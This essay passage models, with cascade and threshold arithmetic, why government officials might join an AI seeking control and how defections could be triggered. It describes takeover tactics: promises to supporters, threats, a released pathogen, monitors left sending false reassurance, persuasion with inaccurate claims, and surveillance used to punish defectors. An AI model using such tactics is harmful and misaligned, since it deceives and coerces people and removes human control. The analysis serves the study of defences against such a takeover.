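Suppose copies of the AI run where no government can reach them, and robots maintain their power supply. Neither the official nor her colleagues can then affect who wins, but she may still learn something about q from her colleagues' choices. This case therefore comes closest to the original theory of informational cascades.

However, even if she were sure the AI would win, that would not be enough to make her join. An AI that doesn't need people's help has little reason to reward them for it. If it would treat supporters and bystanders alike, b is zero and she gains nothing by joining.

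The official has a reason to join only if she thinks the AI will treat its supporters differently from everyone else. In one of Shulman's scenarios, an AI releases a deadly pathogen and protects only those who surrender. If surviving is worth 100 to her and joining has a downside of 5, she should join once she thinks the AI has more than a 5% chance of winning.

Her colleagues are unlikely to know much about b. An engineer may have private evidence about the AI's backup copies, but nobody has seen how it behaves after a victory. Its conduct so far may reveal little, because an AI that planned to betray its supporters would have good reason to keep its promises until it no longer needed them. If it would behave the same way whether or not it was honest, its good behavior is no evidence of honesty. A thousand colleagues who joined because the AI had kept its word would have no better evidence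 about what it would do later.

### An AI that needs people

An AI may instead depend on people to run power stations, sign orders or enforce them. Each person who joins it then makes its victory more likely, even if they know nothing about its strength.

In the earlier example where joining helps a side to win, the reward is 10, the cost is 5 and the official's threshold is 50%. Shulman points out that an AI needs fewer allies if it makes them more capable. Suppose the support of a tenth of the officials, rather than all of them, is enough to raise the AI's chance of winning from 20% to 80%. The official's threshold then falls to 5%, although her preferences haven't changed. The support of the few people who control something the AI needs may matter more than that of hundreds of others.

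People whom the AI needs can also bargain with it. An official who doubts its promises may ask for a benefit in advance, and Shulman expects an AI to offer some benefits that people could verify immediately. An advance benefit doesn't depend on who wins, so it lowers the net cost of joining. If the official receives 3 in advance, her net cost falls from 5 to 2, and she should join if she thinks the AI has more than a 20% chance of winning, rather than more than 50%.

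An official who believes in the AI's cause may still let others take the risk, as some students in Hong Kong seem to have done. But if only supporters receive the reward, she has to support the AI to get it.

### Institutions that can still punish

Now suppose the ministry can identify collaborators but has the staff to punish only five. Each of the five would lose 40. If there are N collaborators, with N at least five, each has a 5/N chance of punishment and an expected loss of 200/N.

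If the reward for joining is 10 and the AI has a 60% chance of winning, the expected reward is 6, and the official should join if that would make more than 33 collaborators, including her. If news raises the AI's chance to 80%, the expected reward rises to 8, and she needs only more than 25. With 30 collaborators, she would stay out before the news and join after it, even if nobody else had joined in the meantime. Good news can therefore replace some of the safety of a larger crowd.

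A larger crowd protects its members only if the ministry's ability to punish doesn't grow with it. A log of who had ignored each order might let the ministry punish every collaborator after the struggle. Joining would then be dangerous mainly if the AI lost, and a larger crowd would make joining safer only by making an AI victory more likely or by including people the ministry couldn't do without.

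### Rewards that run out

Rewards may shrink as supporters multiply. Suppose the AI divides 400 equally among its supporters, so that each receives 400/N if it wins. With the ministry's limited capacity to punish, the official should join when

q × 400/N > 200/N.

The number of others who join, N, affects both her reward and her risk, but it cancels out, so she should join whenever the AI is more likely than not to win. Her colleagues' choices can then influence her only as evidence of whether it will win.

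If the cost of joining is 5 for everyone, regardless of the crowd's size, the same shared reward limits how large the movement can grow. With a 60% chance of victory, each of N supporters expects a reward of 240/N, which exceeds 5 only when N is below 48. The 48th official would expect a reward of exactly 5, so joining would be no better than staying out.

An AI that controlled enormous resources might not have to divide material rewards so thinly. Positions of influence would be harder to share, since only one official can run a ministry. The AI might also reserve its best rewards for early supporters. That could produce the instigators needed to start a threshold cascade, but people would have less reason to join once those rewards had been given out.

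A bonus for joining early also makes early support weaker evidence that the AI will win. If an official gives up 5 to join and receives 10 if the AI wins, she joins only if she thinks the AI has more than a 50% chance of winning. If the bonus raises the reward to 20, any chance above 25% is enough. A later official who didn't know about the bonus would overestimate her colleague's confidence in the AI.

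### Joining on evidence and staying for safety

Officials may rely heavily on one another's judgment because an AI's strength is hard to assess. In the interview with Patel, Shulman describes how people could lose control of the computers meant to monitor an AI and still receive reassuring reports from them. An engineer who worked closely with the AI might notice the problem first, so if she joined its side after years of containing it, her colleagues would have good reason to suspect that she knew something they didn't. And if the winner will determine everyone's future, an official may care far more about predicting the winner than about how many others take the same side.

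However, the engineer's reasons may differ from what her colleagues assume. Shulman suggests that an AI could learn individual leaders' movements and threaten to assassinate them. If it secretly threatened one well-informed person, others could take her change of sides as evidence that the AI would win. One threat could then start an informational cascade among people the AI had never contacted.

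The best argument for the threshold model is that the official could know exactly how likely the AI was to win and still need to know whether the ministry would punish her, or whether she would be the only one refusing. She bears those consequences herself, but her choice may hardly affect whether the AI wins.

The two mechanisms could operate one after the other. Suppose 100 officials decide in turn whether to join the AI, and each has a private report on whether it will win that is right 75% of the time. Joining brings a reward of 10 if the AI wins. It also brings a penalty, whether or not the AI wins, of 6 for a lone supporter and 0.05 less for each other supporter, because the ministry finds it harder to punish a crowd. At even odds of victory the expected reward is only 5, so nobody would be the first to join without evidence that the AI will win.

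The first two officials receive favorable reports and join, and the third infers those reports from their choices. Her own report is unfavorable, but she still puts the odds at 3 to 1 in the AI's favor. Her expected reward is 7.5 and her cost is 5.9, so she joins despite her own evidence, and an informational cascade begins.

The fall in cost makes almost no difference until news arrives that the AI is losing. The table shows how accurate that news must be to make an official with an unfavorable private report withdraw support, assuming supporters can withdraw freely.

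| Other supporters | Cost of supporting the AI | Accuracy that the news needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.90 | 68% |
| 50 | 3.50 | 85% |
| 99 | 1.05 | 96% |

If the cost had stayed at 5.90, news with 68% accuracy would have been enough in every row. Safety in numbers did little to start this movement but makes it much harder to reverse.

The order could also be reversed. Bribes or threats might bring in the first supporters, and people who didn't know about the bribes or threats might then join because they thought those supporters had evidence.

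### Many officials with one adviser

In the examples so far, each official has her own evidence. If they all ask the same AI assistant who is winning, they share one piece of evidence, even though each reads the answer alone.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to the simple cascade model. Social media users judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each has a private impression and sees the earlier users' judgments, and everyone sees the same verdict from the AI. If the verdict is at least as accurate as one person's impression, it starts a cascade at once, as a public announcement would if it came before anyone had chosen. The crowd is then exactly as reliable as the AI, however many people agree.

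Lu and colleagues express the weight of the AI's verdict as a number of private impressions,

log[α/(1 − α)] / log[p/(1 − p)],

where α is the accuracy of the AI and p that of a private impression. A verdict that is right 90% of the time is worth two impressions that are right 75% of the time.

Real people may not give the AI's verdict that much weight. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average participant gave the AI's verdict less weight than her own impression, but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. Only a minority relied on the AI enough to follow it on its verdict alone. An assistant might therefore fail to persuade most officials directly but still persuade a few who choose early.

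The official may greatly overestimate the AI's chances if she doesn't realize that her colleagues have consulted the same assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and three colleagues have joined because it told them the AI would win. It then tells her the same thing. If she treats these as four independent reports, she puts the odds that the AI will win at 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because there has been only one report.

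An assistant controlled by the AI in the struggle would be even worse. If it said the AI was winning whether or not it was, its answer would not be evidence. An official who mistook it for an impartial adviser would be confident for no reason, and so would everyone else who asked it.

People's choice of assistant may depend on their peers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds peer influence to a model in which people learn from experience how far to trust an AI, and this allows reliance on the AI to cascade. A threshold process could therefore lead officials to adopt the same assistant, leaving them with little independent evidence about who was winning.

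Feedback between people and an AI assistant can also distort what a group believes. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them with the output of an AI that learns from what people believe. Suppose two of ten officials initially think the AI in the struggle has a 90% chance of winning, and the other eight think it has a 40% chance. Their average is 50%. If the assistant learns only from the two confident officials, perhaps because they write the most, it reports 90%.

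If each official gives equal weight to the assistant's estimate and to the average of all ten officials, all ten move to 70%. If the assistant also moves halfway toward the officials' original average of 50%, it reports 70% too, and nobody has reason to change again. The two officials who wrote the most have raised the officials' average estimate by 20 percentage points without adding new evidence.

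Acemoglu and colleagues find that when a single AI updates quickly on the beliefs of a whole population, no way of weighting its sources reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Local systems that learn from people informed about a particular topic do improve it. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, giving different users different AI signals also helped keep a crowd's judgments informative. A government that wanted its officials' choices to reflect more than one source could give each agency a separate assistant with its own evidence. That would help little if all the assistants ran on the same underlying model or if the AI that seemed to be winning had compromised them all.

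### A contender that can argue

Unlike the urn in a cascade experiment, an AI in a struggle for control might talk to every official and try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) describes four experiments on how persuasive current systems are. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to increase their agreement.

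The AI systems changed people's ratings more than any group of human persuaders did. In the first experiment, they changed ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased them by about 7 pence.

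Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems provided. They wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants showed little ability to tell when a persuader was making things up.

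If these results carried over to the officials, a losing AI might convince many of them that it was winning. False claims about its strength would distort each official's estimate of q, and false claims that her colleagues were about to join could bring her expectations past the tipping point. Arguments that the AI deserved to win could change what she wanted, a change neither model covers.

The experiments call for some caution because the participants were online volunteers discussing ordinary policies with a stranger who had no power over them. An official would know that the AI had a stake in her decision, though knowing this might not fully protect her from persuasion. Shulman thinks persuasion would be one of many tools, and says people resist it a good deal.

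The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants made a new decision about donating, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on it.

Temporary persuasion could still have a lasting effect if the payoff from supporting the AI depended on how many others supported it. In the example with 100 officials, suppose the AI persuades 25 to join, and its arguments then wear off until they put its chance of winning at 50%. With 24 fellow supporters, each faces a cost of 4.8 and an expected reward of 5, so all 25 stay. Any other officials who think the odds are even now have reason to join too. If the AI had persuaded only 15, the cost would have been 5.3, and all of them would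 have left once its arguments wore off.

### Four shocks

Either mechanism could produce the same crowd, so the differences between them might be clearest when something goes wrong for the AI. Four kinds of shock would affect people who follow evidence differently from people who follow payoffs.

Suppose the authorities retake a data center on live television. If officials joined the AI's side because they thought their colleagues had evidence, even a fairly weak sign of defeat could change their minds, unless they had already seen strong public evidence of the AI's success. If they stay because they feel safer in numbers, the table above suggests that the same setback could break up their support early on but not later.

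A televised setback could also break up a threshold crowd by persuading each official that others were about to leave. The effect would be greatest if the AI needed human support to win, since each expected departure would lower its chances. Sending the same news to each official privately would be less effective, because they wouldn't know that the others had heard it.

An independent expert body might examine the AI and report that it is weaker than it seems. Officials who have been relying on their colleagues' choices should respond strongly, since the assessment gives them the kind of evidence they were trying to infer from those choices. Suppose such assessments are right nine times in ten. In the example with 100 officials, someone with an unfavorable private report would then put the AI's chance of winning at 25%, for an expected reward of 2.5. She would leave if 50 others supported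 the AI, because the cost of supporting it would be 3.5, but she would stay if 99 others did, because the cost would be only 1.05.

Collecting the officials' unused private reports might be enough even then. If a majority of eleven new reports showed that the AI was losing, that majority would have about a 97% chance of being right, just above the 96% needed for her to leave the crowd of 100. But the assessors would need tools that the AI hadn't compromised. Shulman warns that software for detecting an AI's lies or examining its internal workings also runs on computers that the AI might control. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, expert review helped mainly while people still relied on their own impressions, which suggests that assessing the AI early would help more than assessing it late.

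An honest assessment could also find that the AI really was winning. That would strengthen support for it among officials who followed the evidence, and might give frightened officials even less reason to resist.

**Visible holdouts.** If officials treat other people's choices as evidence of who is winning, an engineer who has inspected the AI's backup copies and still refuses to help it could change many minds. A judge known to refuse on principle would reveal little about who was winning. But if officials are afraid to refuse alone, the judge's refusal may sway them as much as the engineer's, because after either one they would no longer be the only ones refusing.

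Holdouts may not stop others from supporting the AI if all they provide is company. In the example, an official who gives the AI a 75% chance of winning has an expected reward of 7.5 and would lose at most 6 by joining, so she would support it even if everyone else refused. If a setback lowered her estimate to 50%, she would leave once fewer than 20 others still supported the AI. A setback and holdouts together might therefore end her support even if neither would alone.

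If the AI has threatened everyone who refuses, each day that a holdout goes unpunished is some evidence that it is unable or unwilling to carry out its threats. That evidence could affect even officials who learned nothing from her about the AI's chances of winning.

**An amnesty for defectors.** Suppose an official has already helped the AI openly. If the ministry wins, it will punish her with a loss of 20, whether or not she leaves the AI's side now. If the AI wins, she will receive 10 only if she stays. Without an amnesty, she does better to stay as long as the AI has any chance of winning.

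An amnesty removes the punishment if she leaves. Staying is then worthwhile only if

10q > 20(1 − q),

which means that the AI's chance of winning must be more than two thirds. If she now puts it at 75%, the amnesty alone won't bring her back. But a public report against the AI would then need an accuracy of only a little more than 60% to do so, whereas without the amnesty no report short of certain proof would have worked.

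The amnesty gives officials no direct evidence that the AI is losing, so it shouldn't persuade someone who cares only about being right. It might even persuade her that the ministry is desperate. If a losing ministry is twice as likely to offer an amnesty as a winning one, the offer raises her odds on the AI from 3:1 to 6:1. Announcing the amnesty just after a government success might reduce this effect. The ministry would also have to exclude anyone who joined the AI's side after the announcement, or the promise of forgiveness would make joining safer.

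### Monitoring and punishment by the AI

All four shocks would work less well if the AI could watch people and punish those who left. Suppose it would impose a loss of 30 on each defector after winning. Even with the amnesty, the official should now stay if

10q + 30q > 20(1 − q),

so she would remain on its side as long as she thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of winning. She might publicly support an AI that she expected to lose.

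Punishment would also change what an official could learn from her colleagues' behavior. If everyone obeys because refusing is too dangerous, their obedience shows only that they believe the threat. An official who knew this would stop treating the size of the crowd as evidence that the AI was strong, but one who thought her colleagues had joined freely could still be misled by their preference falsification.

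Defectors might also be safer if they left together. If 50 people left and the AI could punish only five of them, each would face a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 if it won. The official should then leave if she thought its chance of winning was below about 61%. If the AI could punish every defector, she should leave only if she thought its chance was below 33%, however many people left with her.

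Shulman thinks an AI that controlled territory could come close to such complete enforcement. It could analyze sound and video from billions of smartphones and other devices, and detect a rebellion as soon as it began. He concludes that people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier, because an insurgency against such an AI would fail. Monitoring could also remove one source of surprise in Kuran's model of revolution, in which even the rulers don't know how many people secretly oppose them. An AI that listened to private conversations might know which officials wanted to leave before those officials knew about one another.

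An AI that still needed people could not punish them so freely. If 50 engineers kept its power stations running and all walked out, the AI would lose their work whether it punished them or not. They would have the most bargaining power while it had no machines to replace them.
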